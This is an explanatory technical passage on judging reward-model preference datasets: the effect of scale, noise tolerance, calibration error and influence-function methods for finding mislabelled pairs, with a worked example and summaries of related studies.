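Developers can measure the effect of scale by comparing the accuracy of a reward model trained on the whole dataset with that of one trained on 10 to 25% of it. Doubling the PKU-SafeRLHF data raised accuracy on that dataset's own test pairs by 2.4 to 4.7%, the largest gain among the four datasets tested. On RewardBench, more data often didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. A small gain suggests that the developer should spend money on different prompts instead of more data of the same kind.

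To measure tolerance of noise, Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels and calculated the share of the original accuracy that remained. Llama 2 7B kept 94.6% of its accuracy on a set of Chatbot Arena preferences and 78.9% on HH-RLHF. They suggest that better datasets tolerate more noise, but the measure doesn't subtract the 50% that guessing would score. A fall from 60% to 56% therefore keeps more of the original accuracy than a fall from 90% to 82% (93% against 91%), even though it loses twice as much of the advantage over guessing (40% against 20%). The result also depends on the base model, since the chat version of Llama 2 7B kept 92.7% on HH-RLHF, part of which Meta had used to train it.

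Shen and colleagues also recommend reporting calibration error, the difference between a reward model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. But low calibration error doesn't show that the labels are clean. Reversing 30% of UltraFeedback's labels lowered the error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model became less overconfident.

The measure of a pair's information is the cosine similarity between its two responses. Training only on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 often helped a reward model with 350 million parameters, but it made little difference to models with a billion or more, so similarity is a poor guide to how much a dataset can improve a large model.

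### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate how removing one training pair would change a model's results, without retraining it. They need a small validation set of trusted pairs. The influence of pair i is

−gᵥ · H⁻¹gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the pair's loss, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that loss fastest, and gᵥ is the same for the validation loss. H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the trained model. A positive influence means that the pair raises the validation loss, so removing it should help.

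In a reward model with one weight, all of these are single numbers. Suppose the weight is 1, H is 100, and the chosen response in a validation pair scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, which gives gᵥ = −0.27. A correctly labelled training pair with a reward gap of 2 has gᵢ = −0.24 and an influence of −0.0006, so it helps slightly. If the label is reversed, gᵢ is 1.76 and the influence is +0.0047, so the pair is harmful and its effect is about seven times as large.

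The calculation is much harder for a language model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained only a small set of added parameters, approximated H⁻¹, and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which reduces storage for 15,000 pairs from 2.4 terabytes to about 4 gigabytes.

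One study used influence estimates to look for labeller bias in HH-RLHF. In one experiment, it reversed 6.6% of the labels to favour longer responses, then computed influence on a validation set in which every chosen response was both helpful and short. This method found the altered pairs better than GPT-4o or standard outlier detection did. Because it checks labels against a separate validation set, it can in principle detect a bias that runs through the whole dataset, unlike a filter that looks for labels that conflict with the rest of the data. But the developer has to suspect the bias already to build that validation set.

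When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original labels, people judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled. Reversing every flagged label would therefore have introduced about as many errors as it fixed.

The evidence that removing such pairs improves a reward model is weaker. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested this with about 8,500 pairs of short summaries and a 1-billion-parameter model. Removing the 10% of pairs with the most harmful estimated influence raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. The study also left out the texts being summarised, so the model couldn't compare the summaries with them. A simpler method that ignores H was no better than random selection at finding harmful pairs, but it was better than influence functions at finding helpful ones.

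Gradient methods can also work with DPO. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts one called LESS to trace a policy's unwanted behaviour to its training pairs. The validation set has 150 prompts, each with a harmful response marked as chosen. Training pairs whose gradients point in the same direction as the validation set's are likely to have encouraged the behaviour.

To attribute harm to a stage, a developer can average the influence of pairs by prompt source, response model or labelling vendor. If one vendor's pairs are clearly harmful on average, the developer can check the estimate by retraining once without those pairs and once without the same number of random pairs.
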